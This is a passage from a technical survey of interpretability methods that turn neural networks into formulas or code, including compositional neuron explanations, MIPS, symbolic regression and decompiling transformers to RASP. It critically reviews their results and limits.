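3. Delete every entry whose upper limit is below a score that some other formula is certain to reach.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the list is empty.

Step 3 can't delete the best formula because the upper limits are never too low. To save time, the algorithm starts with rough limits based on totals for the whole dataset. It calculates tighter limits, image by image, only for entries that reach the top of the list.

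La Rosa and Gilpin timed the search on 50 neurons from ResNet-18, with at most three concepts per formula. They compared it with a beam search of width five, half the width that Mu and Andreas report.

| Labels | Concepts | Do labels overlap? | Beam search, seconds per neuron | Optimal search, seconds per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 25 | No | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| ADE20K, extended | 847 | No | 450 | 91 |
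| Broden | 1,198 | Often | 5,929 | 5,768 |

On Broden, the optimal search estimated limits for over 100 million candidates per neuron but calculated the exact IoU of only 47 on average, compared with nearly 54,000 for beam search. The optimal search took about two hours per neuron on two other image classifiers, AlexNet and DenseNet-161. The same limits can speed up beam search, which then returns the same formulas as before in about two minutes. The optimal search slows down on neurons that no formula fits well, because many candidates have similar limits.

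With Broden's overlapping labels, the beam search returned a different formula from the optimal search for 9% of neurons in ResNet-18, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in DenseNet-161. La Rosa and Gilpin summarise this as 10 to 40% of explanations being suboptimal, which overstates beam search's errors. In DenseNet-161, 27% of the differing pairs had the same IoU and differed only in how they joined the concepts, so beam search scored lower on about 28% of neurons. Search errors also explain very little of the poor fit, because where the formulas differed, the optimal search raised the average IoU only from 0.073 to 0.077 in ResNet-18, from 0.046 to 0.049 in AlexNet and from 0.039 to 0.041 in DenseNet-161.

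### The concept list and the threshold

"Optimal" means best among the formulas that the search allows. A neuron that is active when exactly one of two concepts is present needs the formula "(a and not b) or (b and not a)". The search can't find this formula because it uses each concept twice. The search also allows "not" only as an exception to something present, as in "a and not b", so its formulas can only partly describe a neuron that encodes the absence of a concept. *What is Missing?* (2026) describes such neurons and found that inserting the missing concept into the input suppressed their activation.

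The concept list is a more serious restriction. One neuron in a scene classifier seemed to respond to shop windows, but the dataset had no label for them, and the search returned "trade name". *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) removes the need for human labels by using a segmentation model to outline any concept the user names. Adding the missing shop concepts changed the formula and raised its IoU.

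A poor list of concepts can also produce high-scoring explanations that are meaningless. La Rosa and Gilpin examined a network trained to identify bird species, using images and labels of everyday scenes. One of the best-fitting concepts was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, more than three times the average that Mu and Andreas reached with formulas of ten concepts. The bird photographs contain no pool tables, so the match doesn't explain how the network tells birds apart. Automatic outlines introduce further errors, such as storage tanks labelled as arcade machines. For the highest activations in the scene classifier, formulas based on human and automatic outlines shared only 56% of their concepts.

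The threshold also matters, because a formula fitted to the top 0.5% of activations doesn't describe the rest. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, sorted each neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searched for a formula for each range. One neuron responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks at different strengths. By their count, which they acknowledge is subjective, about 85% of neurons responded to unrelated concepts somewhere across the five ranges.

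Their results also show that a high IoU can be misleading. In ResNet-18, 93% of the formulas for the lowest range were vague combinations like "black or blue or grey", and the search returned the same kind of formula for untrained networks. Yet the average IoU was 0.27 in the lowest range and 0.09 in the highest. A broad formula easily overlaps with widespread activity, so IoU scores should be compared with a good baseline, such as the scores for an untrained network.

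### Whether the network uses what the formula describes

Even with the right concepts and a sensible threshold, the best formula only describes a correlation. For one neuron, beam search returned "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", while the optimal search returned "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit". The two formulas have the same IoU because no image in the dataset has both the ball pit and the dining room label. For an image of a ball pit in a dining room, however, the first formula predicts that the neuron is inactive and the second that it is active. La Rosa and Gilpin prefer the second because the data contain no evidence for the exception in the first, but the data also contain no evidence for the second formula's prediction about such an image.

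New images could settle such cases. *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) generates images from a neuron's label and checks whether they activate the neuron more than ordinary images do. It tests only labels with a single concept, but an image generator could presumably draw a ball pit in a dining room too. *LINE* (2026) instead removes an object from a photograph while preserving the rest. Removing a volcano or a steam train reduced the matching neuron's activation to almost nothing. This is good evidence that the neuron responds to the object and not to its usual surroundings, though it doesn't show what the network does with the neuron's activation.

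Mu and Andreas edited inputs to change the network's answer. The neuron for water that isn't blue contributed strongly to the answer "swimming hole", and when they coloured the water blue, the answer changed to "grotto". They did the same with a model that predicts whether one sentence follows from another. One of its neurons responded to the word "nobody" in the second sentence. When they changed the second sentence from "The ladies are cooking" to "Nobody but the ladies are cooking", the model wrongly labelled the pair a contradiction.

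*Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Explanations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) applies the method to a small network that lands a simulated spacecraft. One neuron's formula was mainly the condition that the craft was to the right of the landing pad. When Jiang and colleagues moved the craft to the left, the neuron's value fell from 4.00 to −4.48, and the network switched from the left engine to the main engine. They conclude that the neuron triggers the correction. But moving the craft changes the input to the whole network, so other neurons could have caused the switch. A better test would change this neuron's value and leave the craft where it was.

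La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco did intervene on activations. Masking the top 0.5% changed 12.9% of the network's predictions, and masking any one of the five ranges changed between 9.7% (for the lowest range) and 13.8%. Most of the formulas for the lowest range were meaningless, so the experiment shows that the network uses these activations but doesn't support the formulas. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) finds that zeroing only the range of activations associated with a concept affects that concept more precisely than zeroing the whole neuron. This links ranges to what the network does, but only for single concepts.

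None of these experiments replaced a neuron's output with its formula's output. Mu and Andreas raised this possibility as an open question and warned against treating their formulas as causal proof. Such a test would be difficult in practice because later layers use the neuron's exact values, while the formula gives only a yes or a no. The researcher would have to choose a number for each answer, as Palumbo and colleagues did for their 2-SAT network. With a threshold at the top 0.5% of activations, the number for "no" would have to represent the other 99.5%.

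## Turning hidden states into symbols and fitting code to them

A formula for one neuron leaves the rest of the network unexplained. Michaud and colleagues try to convert a whole network into Python. Their 2024 method, MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis), works on recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each step to the next:

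$$h_i = f(h_{i-1}, x_i), \qquad y_i = g(h_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is the input at step $i$, $h_i$ is the hidden state, $y_i$ is the output, and $f$ and $g$ are small MLPs. Any information the network keeps about earlier inputs has to be in $h$. So if we know what $h$ stands for and how each step changes it, we can write the network as a program with a loop.

### From weights to symbols

MIPS starts by looking for the smallest network that solves the task. Five settings determine the network's size, with about 75 million possible combinations. MIPS ranks these from simple to complex and moves up the ranking, training five networks for each combination it tries, until one network gets every answer right on a batch of 65,536 test sequences. Then it searches back down for a simpler combination that also works. The resulting size is often informative. For example, when the task is to repeat the number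 from $k$ steps earlier, the smallest network has $k+1$ numbers in its hidden state, just enough to store the current number and the $k$ before it.

The weights of even the smallest network usually look random, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Multiplying the hidden state by any invertible matrix leaves every output unchanged if the neighbouring weights are adjusted to compensate. MIPS uses this freedom to find coordinates in which the entries of the hidden state interact as little as possible, and then rounds any weight within 0.01 of an integer. This step, called normalisation, can make the final code far easier to read. From a network that sums the last five numbers, MIPS without normalisation produced a correct program with lines like `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. With normalisation, the program from the same network stores the last five numbers in five variables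 and adds them up.

Next, MIPS runs the network on many sequences and collects the hidden states. On tasks with bits or integers, these tend to form clusters. If they represent integers, the clusters lie on a regular grid, or lattice. Suppose the hidden state is a single number that takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The gaps between neighbours are 1.5, 3.0 and 1.5, and the largest number that divides them all is 1.5. This gives

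$$\{1.7,\ 3.2,\ 6.2,\ 7.7\} = 1.5 \times \{1,\ 2,\ 4,\ 5\} + 0.2$$

so the four hidden states stand for 1, 2, 4 and 5. The integer 3 is missing only because it did not come up in the data. The labels 0, 1, 3 and 4 with an offset of 1.7 would fit equally well, since nothing in the hidden states marks where counting begins. That is probably why some of the generated programs look strange. The one for a running total starts a variable at 884, subtracts each new number from it, and outputs 884 minus the result.

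For longer hidden states, the equation becomes $h = Ak + b$, where $k$ is a list of integers, the columns of $A$ are the steps of the grid in each direction, and $b$ is the offset. MIPS finds the grid from the areas or volumes of its cells instead of the gaps between points. Real hidden states are noisy, so MIPS tries many tolerances and keeps the grid that describes the data most briefly. Michaud and colleagues call this an integer autoencoder because it compresses hidden states into integers that can be used to approximately reconstruct them.

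Bits are harder to label. For the addition of two binary numbers, 10,000 hidden states formed four tight clusters, enough for two bits. But clusters that represent bits don't always form a regular shape, so their positions may not reveal which one is 00 and which is 01. The Boolean autoencoder therefore tries every labelling and keeps the one that leads to the shortest program. With $b$ bits there are $2^b$ clusters and $(2^b)!$ labellings:

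| Bits | Clusters | Labellings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 24 |
| 3 | 8 | 40,320 |
| 4 | 16 | about 21 trillion |

MIPS found a program that stores three bits and computes the parity of the last three bits (whether the number of ones among them is odd). A program of the same form for the last four bits would have to store four bits, and finding it would require a search through 21 trillion labellings. MIPS failed on that task, but Michaud and colleagues don't say whether the labelling was the reason.

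### From symbols to code

Once every hidden state has a symbol, MIPS can write $f$ and $g$ as lookup tables. For binary addition, the new state depends only on how many ones there are among the old carry and the two current digits:

| Number of ones | New output bit | New carry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |

The last step is to fit a formula to each table by symbolic regression. For bits, MIPS can always list the rows where the result is 1 and join them with "or". If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also tries a formula based on the number of ones, and it returns the shortest correct formula. With `b` as the carry and `c` and `d` as the digits, it found

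```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d > 1
```

where `^` gives 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. This is ordinary column addition with a carry. For integers, MIPS first tries a linear formula with rounded coefficients. If that fails, it goes through all formulas of up to six symbols, built from ten operations such as addition, remainder and absolute value, and checks each against 100 data points.

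Michaud and colleagues count a task as solved if the program gets every answer right, which tests only the outputs. The programs have further support because their variables come from the network's hidden states. If the labels are right, interchange interventions on the hidden state should have the effects that the program predicts, since nothing else passes between steps. Michaud and colleagues did not run these interventions. A lookup table describes only the inputs and outputs of $f$, so within a single step the MLP may compute the carry quite differently from the formula.

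The program for "and" shows how faithfulness and brevity can conflict. The task is to output 1 when both current bits are 1, so `c and d` would be enough. The generated program instead keeps two state variables and updates one of them with a formula of six clauses. Working through the clauses shows that the program also records whether a pair of unequal bits came directly after a pair of zeros, which never affects the output. If the network's hidden state also carries this useless memory, the long program is more faithful to the network than `c and d`.

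### What MIPS solved and where it failed

The benchmark has 62 tasks, and MIPS solved 32. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped every task that their networks failed to learn perfectly, so the 30 failures are failures of extraction, not of training. In the journal version, they list which kind of regression each task called for:

| Regression | Tasks | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | 17 |
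| Boolean | 15 | 10 |
| Search over integer formulas | 27 | 5 |
| None suitable | 2 | 0 |

More than half of the successes are therefore linear tasks, such as adding or copying recent numbers. Outside these, small changes to a task often made the method fail. It solved running addition modulo 3 but not modulo 4 through 8, and it solved addition in base 2 but not in bases 3 through 7.

Michaud and colleagues identify two main causes of failure. One is that networks use continuous values to track the most frequent number so far. The other is noise. When a few entries in the lookup table are wrong, no short formula fits it exactly, even if a person could guess the rule from the table. This happened in the task of subtracting the previous number's absolute value from the current number's. A search that tolerated a few errors might solve some of these tasks, but it would also have to distinguish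 noise from real quirks of the network.

GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, solved 30 of the tasks, including 11 that MIPS missed, but it missed 13 that MIPS solved. The comparison dates from January 2024, so it is weak evidence about current language models. It was also uneven, because GPT-4 Turbo saw one list of ten numbers with the matching output list and had three attempts, whereas the networks behind MIPS trained for at least 10,000 steps on 4,096 sequences at a time. Ten numbers may not determine the rule, since infinitely many programs fit any finite set of examples, as Chan and Cotterell (2026) point out in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*. They raised accuracy on one benchmark by up to 22 percentage points by using a language model's guesses to choose which further examples to ask for.

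Newer models do far better on related problems. In *DatalogBench* (2026), which tests how well systems write programs in the logic language Datalog, Claude Opus 5 solved 75.7% of tasks from a description and one example. Symbolic synthesisers that learn from examples solved at most 36.0%. In any case, GPT-4 Turbo never had access to the networks, so its programs could explain the tasks but not how a network performs them. Michaud and colleagues say they wanted a proof of principle, not a better way to write code.

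### Symbolic regression on ordinary networks

MIPS's search stops at formulas of six symbols. PySR, a widely used tool for symbolic regression, finds longer ones with an evolutionary search. It keeps several populations of formulas and randomly alters formulas, swaps parts between them, simplifies them and tunes their constants. It then returns the most accurate formula at each complexity. Complexity is the total number of operations, variables and constants, so $2u+v$ has a complexity of five.

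Tan, Soubki and Cranmer (2026), in *SymTorch*, apply PySR to parts of ordinary networks. They record a component's inputs and outputs, fit a formula to each output, and can then run the network with the formulas in place of the component. This works well when the architecture already divides the problem into small parts. In their network for simulated particles, one MLP computes the force between two particles and another computes the resulting motion. If each MLP has a million candidate formulas, fitting them separately means considering two million candidates instead of a trillion pairs. Tan and colleagues recovered the correct force law in all four systems they tried.

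However, a formula can recover the correct law without explaining the network. In another experiment, formulas fitted to an MLP predicted new trajectories of a chaotic system better than the MLP did. Tan and colleagues suggest that the MLP had overfitted to its one training trajectory and learned piecewise rules of thumb. This result is welcome to a physicist, but the formulas leave out whatever made the MLP's predictions worse, so they are less faithful to the MLP.

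The MLPs in language models have far too many inputs and outputs for PySR, so Tan and colleagues first compressed the activations to the few directions along which they vary most, then fitted formulas to the compressed values. Replacing one to seven MLP layers in this way made the model worse at predicting text, but at most settings compression alone did nearly as much damage. This suggests that the main difficulty was that the information the formulas needed did not fit into a few numbers.

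### Training a network that is already a program

Some researchers avoid this difficulty by constraining the network before training. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) designed a transformer that converts directly into Python. Its design is modelled on RASP, a small programming language for transformer operations. The residual stream consists of separate named variables, and each component adds a new variable without overwriting the old ones. An attention head reads one variable as its query and another as its key, and copies a value from a position where the two match under a learned rule. A variant counts the matches instead. The MLPs are lookup tables with two inputs. A component may at first read a blend of several variables so that gradient descent can work, and training gradually narrows the blend to one.

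The conversion is exact, so the Python program computes the same thing as the finished network. No method for ordinary networks can guarantee this faithfulness. But the network may still perform poorly, and the code may be hard to understand. Friedman and colleagues found programs with over 99% accuracy on five of seven small algorithmic tasks. On harder versions with longer inputs and larger vocabularies, their networks fell behind standard transformers, sometimes by 50 percentage points or more. They could often write a correct program by hand in the same format, so they attribute the gap more to training than to the format.

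Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, found that per-token accuracy had hidden many of such programs' failures. When listing values by how often they occur, the program got 82.89% of tokens right but only 16.45% of complete answers. Sharpening the blends could also reduce accuracy. At one point in training, a network for addition answered 90.50% of problems correctly in its blended form, while the code extracted then got 14.16% right.

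Readable code helped Lee and colleagues find errors. One program, which counts how often each value occurs in a list, made no mistakes on its test sample, but when given seven copies of 4, it answered six. From the code, they could see that it had counted to seven correctly but could not output "7", because no training example had required that answer. After they added training examples with larger counts, five retrained networks were right on all 335,922 possible inputs. They had less success with the program that ranks values by frequency, which has 96 learned components and over 2,000 lines of Python. They could trace why it gave particular wrong answers but did not recover its overall algorithm.

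### The Discrete Transformer

In *Weights to Code*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026) aim for shorter programs that can also handle continuous values. In their Discrete Transformer, every variable in the residual stream is a single number. Attention heads only copy a number from one position to another. All nonlinear arithmetic happens in tiny MLPs that normally take two numbers and produce one. The network's output is a weighted sum of all the variables.

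Each component has to learn which variables to read, and temperature annealing turns this into a discrete choice. The network gives every available variable a score, divides the scores by a temperature $\tau$, and converts them into weights. With softmax, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give these weights:

| Temperature | Weights |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995, 0.00005, almost 0 |

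Training begins at a temperature of 10, where a component reads a nearly even blend of variables, and ends at 0.1, where it reads almost only one. Zhang and colleagues also add random noise to the scores so that the network tries different choices, and they gradually replace softmax with sparsemax, a similar function that can set weights to exactly zero. The networks usually learned the task using blends and settled on discrete choices slightly later. In an oversized network, lowering the temperature four times as slowly reduced the error on one task from about 0.004 to 0.0000004.

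After training, the extraction has three parts:

1. **Attention heads.** A program tests two hypotheses about each head. Either the head always copies from a fixed distance back, in which case its attention lies along one diagonal of the attention matrix, or it copies the largest or smallest value in a window of recent positions. A head passes if it fits one of these patterns often enough.
2. **MLPs.** PySR fits a formula to the recorded inputs and outputs of each MLP. With only two inputs, it can often find an exact one.
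3. **Assembly.** Starting from the output, the method discards variables with very small weights. It replaces each remaining variable with the formula or copying rule that produced it, and repeats this until only the original inputs are left.

The parity of the last two bits is a good example. One attention head copies the previous bit $x_{t-1}$, and PySR finds that an MLP computes roughly

$$v = 3.57\,(x_{t-1} - 0.41)(x_t - 0.41) - 0.61$$

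The output is $-0.56v$ plus 0.17 times each bit. When we multiply this out, the constants nearly cancel, and what is left is approximately

$$y_t = x_t + x_{t-1} - 2x_t x_{t-1}$$

This is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ. Few people would recognise parity in the raw code, so the final algebraic simplification provides much of the legibility.

### How it compares with MIPS

Zhang and colleagues tested the Discrete Transformer on 24 tasks with whole-number answers, most of them from the MIPS benchmark. Its extracted programs were perfect on 20, and they report 21 for MIPS. The Discrete Transformer solved none of the three tasks that MIPS had failed, and it reached only 99% on binary addition, which MIPS solved perfectly. Its advantage is on five additional tasks with continuous values, such as a moving average and a damped oscillator, to which MIPS does not apply. The programs'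 typical errors on these were below 0.01.

The comparison is loose. The 24 tasks leave out most of those MIPS failed on, including addition modulo 4 to 8. Two of MIPS's 21 successes, the maximum and minimum of the last two numbers, do not appear in Michaud and colleagues' own results. Those results list only the maximum and minimum of all numbers so far, and MIPS failed on both. The networks are also given different problems. For a running total, MIPS's network has to keep the total in its hidden state. The Discrete Transformer receives its earlier answers as part of the input, so its program only adds the previous answer to the new number. The program reads the new number from nine positions back, which works only because every list has ten numbers.

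Some attention heads fit neither hypothesis. Zhang and colleagues report that these unmatched heads never matter to the final program. In the network for "and", for example, one head has a disordered attention pattern, but no later component reads its output, so it cannot affect the answer. Showing this in an ordinary transformer would require an ablation, but here the wiring is enough. Other unmatched heads do feed into the output with very small weights, and whether they matter depends on the threshold for treating a weight as negligible.

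The choice of tasks also helps explain why no important heads went unmatched. When Zhang and colleagues added a task that requires looking up a value by its key, they had to add a third hypothesis, and a task that requires averaging needed a fourth. The number of inputs to each MLP also has to suit the task. In a small network, MLPs with two inputs failed on the parity of the last three bits, while MLPs with three inputs solved it. In both cases the researchers knew the answer and could adjust the method to suit it, but nobody knows the answer for most of what a language model does.

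### What networks built for legibility can teach

These networks are legible because their designers made them keep every variable separate, which rules out the superposition that makes ordinary networks so hard to interpret. A program extracted from a Discrete Transformer is therefore not direct evidence of how GPT-2 or Llama performs the same task. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that, under these constraints, some computations may need a network whose depth grows with the length of the input, and they have tested only small models. The constraints also don't guarantee a legible program, since the ranking program is 2,000 lines long.

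This objection applies only partly to MIPS. It uses ordinary recurrent networks, and nothing forces their hidden states into clusters. But it searches for the smallest network that works, on tasks made of bits and integers, and this also favours networks that are easy to read.

Zhang and colleagues reply that their architecture is useful as a testbed, because researchers can control which algorithm it learns. When they removed the MLPs from the network that finds the larger of two numbers, it stopped calculating the answer and used attention to copy the larger number instead. In a task that simulates a spring, the network normally learned

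$$y_t = y_{t-1} - y_{t-2} + x_t$$

When they hid the two most recent answers, it learned

$$y_t = -y_{t-3} + x_t + x_{t-1}$$

The two rules are equivalent, which follows from using the first rule to replace $y_{t-1}$ with $y_{t-2} - y_{t-3} + x_{t-1}$. The result is a pair of networks that give the same outputs by different known methods, as needed to test whether an interpretability technique can tell two algorithms apart. Sun and Toneva built such networks by writing the algorithms in by hand. Networks that learn their algorithms are more realistic test cases because they also pick up redundant parts and clumsy shortcuts.

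This reply is convincing but limited, as Zhang and colleagues have not yet used their networks to test any other technique. Such tests would be more informative when a technique fails than when it succeeds. A method that cannot find the right program in a network with cleanly separated variables is unlikely to find it in a language model, but success in such a network would not show that the method can handle superposition.

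## Rewriting a trained transformer as a program and pruning it

The weights of ordinary transformers are not designed to be readable. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translate these weights into code. If one assumption holds, the code computes exactly the same thing as the network, but it can be hundreds of thousands of lines long. They then use gradient descent to remove most of the lines.

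### A programming language for transformers

The code is in a version of RASP, a language that Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each position in the input, and there are three main kinds of operation:

- `select` compares positions with one another and marks the pairs that meet a condition, such as "both hold the same character". The result is a grid of true and false values, like a simplified attention matrix.
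- `aggregate` averages a variable over the positions that each position has selected. If the values are 10, 20 and 30, and each position selects itself and everything before it, the result is 10, 15 and 20.
- Elementwise operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP does.

One `select` and one `aggregate` together compute what an attention head computes. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

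Huang and colleagues extracted the following program from a small transformer trained to find the most frequent character in a text. The variable names are simplified:

```
counts     = aggregate(all positions so far, token)
scores     = project(counts, same character)
prediction = softmax(scores)
```

For the text "obro", the network reads a start marker, the four letters and a separator before answering. At the separator, the first line averages over these six positions, which gives "o" a share of 2/6 and "b", "r" and the two markers 1/6 each. The second line multiplies each letter's share by 10,000 and ignores the markers, so "o" scores about 3,333 and the other letters about 1,667 each. Softmax then gives "o" almost all the probability.

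### Short programs and longer inputs

Nothing in this program depends on the length of the text, so a network that runs it should also handle texts longer than any in its training data, an ability called length generalisation. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) conjecture that a transformer will probably generalise this way if a simple program in a restricted form of RASP solves the task at every length, and if the training data is varied enough to rule out any shorter program that fails on longer inputs. They trained transformers to count from one number to another on sequences of up to 60 numbers, and the networks were almost perfect on sequences of up to 150.

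*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) gives a mathematical version of the conjecture. It proves that, under an idealised form of training, transformers generalise to longer inputs on tasks that can be expressed in C-RASP, a variant of RASP that counts positions and compares the counts. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) describes C-RASP as the most predictive account so far, but adds that no algorithm can determine how long the training inputs need to be for C-RASP programs in general.

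These results predict how well a network will perform but don't establish what it computes. Zhou and colleagues explicitly don't claim that a trained network's weights resemble the program's. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer whose attention closely followed a RASP program, but they had rewarded it for copying the program's attention patterns. *Tracr* (2023) compiles RASP programs into weights, whereas an explanation must recover a program from weights.

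### From weights to code

Huang and colleagues call their version of the language D-RASP, for "decompiled RASP". Its `select` produces scores instead of true and false values, and its `aggregate` applies softmax to them, as a real attention head does. Every program starts with two variables, `token` and `pos`. At each position, `token` is a list with a 1 in the entry for the current token and 0 everywhere else, and `pos` is the same kind of list for the current position.

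At the bottom of the network, the residual stream is the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. Write $t_i$ and $p_i$ for the two lists at position $i$, $E$ and $P$ for the embedding matrices, and $W$ for the product of a head's query and key matrices. The head's score for positions $i$ and $j$ is then

$$(E t_i + P p_i)^{\top}\, W\, (E t_j + P p_j)$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms, and each becomes a `select` line. The first is

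$$t_i^{\top}\,(E^{\top} W E)\,t_j$$

The matrix in brackets has one row and one column for each token in the vocabulary, so each entry measures how strongly one token attends to another. The other terms do the same for tokens and positions, positions and tokens, and pairs of positions. The coordinates of the residual stream no longer appear, so it doesn't matter here that the network may pack several features into them. MLPs are the exception, because they stay in the program as learned functions at this stage.

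A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a program of 13 lines: four selects, two aggregates, one MLP, five lines that convert variables into logits, and the final softmax. In deeper networks, the program needs a separate variable for each path information can take through the layers, and the number of paths grows exponentially with depth. Huang and colleagues' formula gives about 332,000 lines for a network with four layers of four heads. They report 16,201,616 lines for such a network because they count a version in which each MLP is split into one MLP per input variable. In that version, every layer multiplies the number of variables by ten. The four heads in the last layer each compare 2,000 variables with one another, which takes 16 million lines in total. Because the split version is only an approximation, 16,201,616 is not the length of the exact translation.

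### The obstacle of layer normalisation

The algebra above works only if each component treats a sum as the sum of its parts. Layer normalisation breaks this rule. Before each attention layer and each MLP, and again before the output, a GPT-2-style transformer rescales the residual stream $x$ at each position:

$$\operatorname{LN}(x) = \frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\,\gamma + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the numbers in $x$, $\sigma$ is essentially their standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned. The division by $\sigma$ causes the problem. Without $\gamma$ and $\beta$, the lists (1, −1) and (3, −3) both become (1, −1). Their sum, (4, −4), also becomes (1, −1), although adding the two results would give (2, −2).

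Huang and colleagues therefore replace $\sigma$ with a learned constant wherever it occurs, without changing the network's other weights at this point. They assume that this barely changes the network's behaviour. To support this, they cite *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, in which Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed the division from every size of GPT-2. In the largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, the loss rose by only 0.03.

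This is weaker support than it seems, because Baroni and colleagues removed the normalisation steps one at a time and retrained the weights as they went. Removing all the steps at once damaged the network beyond repair. The result shows that a network much like GPT-2 can do without the division, but GPT-2 itself may still use it. They also found that treating the divisor as fixed in the original GPT-2 Small made estimates of each head's direct effect on the output wrong by an average of 49% of the effect's typical size.

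### Pruning with gates

To shorten the program, Huang and colleagues put a gate on every connection between components. If a component normally sends the activation $a(x)$, the receiving component gets

$$\alpha\, a(x) + (1-\alpha)\, a^{*}$$

where $a^{*}$ is a learned constant that carries no information about the input. With $\alpha = 1$ the connection is intact, and with $\alpha = 0$ it is cut. Training adjusts the constants and the probability $\theta$ of keeping each connection so as to minimise

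$$D_{\text{KL}}(\text{network} \,\|\, \text{pruned network}) + \lambda \sum \theta$$

The first term measures how much the pruned network's predictions differ from the original's, and the second adds a penalty for every connection kept. During training, $\alpha$ often lies between 0 and 1, which gives gradient descent a slope to follow. By the end, most gates either fully keep or fully cut their connections. A larger $\lambda$ gives a shorter but less accurate program.

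Pruning in three stages avoids having to write out 16 million lines. The first stage cuts whole connections between components. The second cuts individual paths through what remains and also tries to split the MLPs. The third cuts individual `select` lines.

The method combines gradient descent with discrete search. Every line of the program comes from rewriting the transformer algebraically, so gradient descent only has to select which lines to keep. Writing a program from scratch would be hard to do with gradient descent. The method then uses discrete search to try to make the remaining lines readable.

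Huang and colleagues judge the program by match accuracy, the share of inputs on which it makes the same prediction as the network at every scored position. They count a decompilation as successful if match accuracy is at least 90%, and choose the shortest program that meets this threshold. The measure is strict for long answers, since one differing token in a hundred makes the whole answer a mismatch. For tasks with a one-token answer, it is simply how often the program and network give the same output.

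High match accuracy is stronger evidence here than it would be for a program written from scratch, because every surviving path comes from the network and pruning is itself a large ablation. But the network may also use other paths, since the match shows only that the surviving ones are enough to reproduce the output. Part of the match may also come from the learned constants and from the split MLPs, which Huang and colleagues newly fit to imitate the original MLPs.

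### Replacing learned matrices with simple ones

A three-line program is still hard to read if one line contains a matrix of 20,000 learned numbers. Huang and colleagues therefore try to replace each learned matrix with one from a small library of standard matrices, called primitives. One primitive selects matching tokens, another selects the position just before the current one, and another selects every third position. The method tries them in a fixed order and accepts the first that preserves at least 95% of the pruned program's match accuracy. A similar library for MLPs includes "leave unchanged" and "keep only the largest entry". If no standard matrix preserves enough accuracy, the method trains the learned matrix to have many zeros and whole-number entries.

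Most lines in the published programs don't match a primitive. Primitives replaced 34% of the selects, 30% of the conversions to logits and 19% of the MLPs, and people have to interpret the rest from heatmaps and sample inputs. Replacement can also reduce accuracy. One program for counting matched its network on 94% of inputs before this step and 86% after it. Another, which finds the majority bit in each of three interleaved strings, fell from 92% to 80%. Both programs met the 90% standard only before replacement, when they were less readable.

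### A program that copies

For copying a list without repeated items, every important operation did match a primitive. With simplified names, the program is

```
1  s1         = select(query=pos, key=pos, key == query - 1)
2  previous   = aggregate(s1, token)
3  s2         = select(query=token, key=previous, key == query)
4  following  = aggregate(s2, token)
5  scores     = project(following, same token)
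6  bias       = fixed scores that favour the end marker
7  prediction = softmax(scores + bias)
```

Suppose the list is 1, 3, 4, 2, and the network has already written 1 and 3 after the separator. Lines 1 and 2 note at each position which token came before:

| Token | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator | 1 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `previous` | start | 1 | 3 | 4 | 2 | separator | 1 |

The current token is the 3 on the right. Line 3 selects positions where `previous` is 3, and the only one holds the 4. Line 4 fetches that 4, and line 5 gives it the highest score. At the separator, a special rule makes line 3 select the token after the start marker, so the copy begins with 1. At the final 2, line 3 selects the separator, the only token that has followed a 2. Line 5 gives markers no score, so the bias in line 6 determines the output, which is the end marker.

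This is the induction head from the Aunt Sally example. Researchers had predicted this mechanism for the task, but the method recovered it from the weights without using that prediction.

The program also shows why the items must be unique. If 3 occurred twice, line 3 would select both of the tokens that followed it, and line 4 would blend them. A network can still copy a list with repeated items by matching on two tokens, as long as no pair of neighbours occurs twice. Huang and colleagues extracted two programs of this kind from a single training run. After 3,300 steps, the network used two selectors, one for each token of the pair, and added their scores. In the finished network, an MLP combined three neighbouring tokens into a single variable. They conclude that the mechanism kept changing after performance had levelled off. Alternatively, both mechanisms may have been present throughout,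 and pruning may have kept a different one each time.

### A program that checks brackets

Another network reads strings of opening brackets, written "a", and closing brackets, written "b", nested at most four deep. At each step it has to list every symbol that could come next, including the end marker. Its program has only four lines:

```
1  shares     = aggregate(all positions so far, token)
2  verdict    = element_wise_op(shares)
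3  scores     = project(verdict, same token)
4  prediction = sigmoid(scores)
```

The sigmoid function gives each symbol its own yes or no, where softmax would make the symbols compete. The first line supplies only shares, while the rules of the language concern depth, which is the number of "a"s minus the number of "b"s. The start marker makes the conversion possible. It occurs exactly once, so its share tells the network how much one symbol is worth:

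$$\text{depth} = \frac{\text{share of a} - \text{share of b}}{\text{share of start markers}}$$

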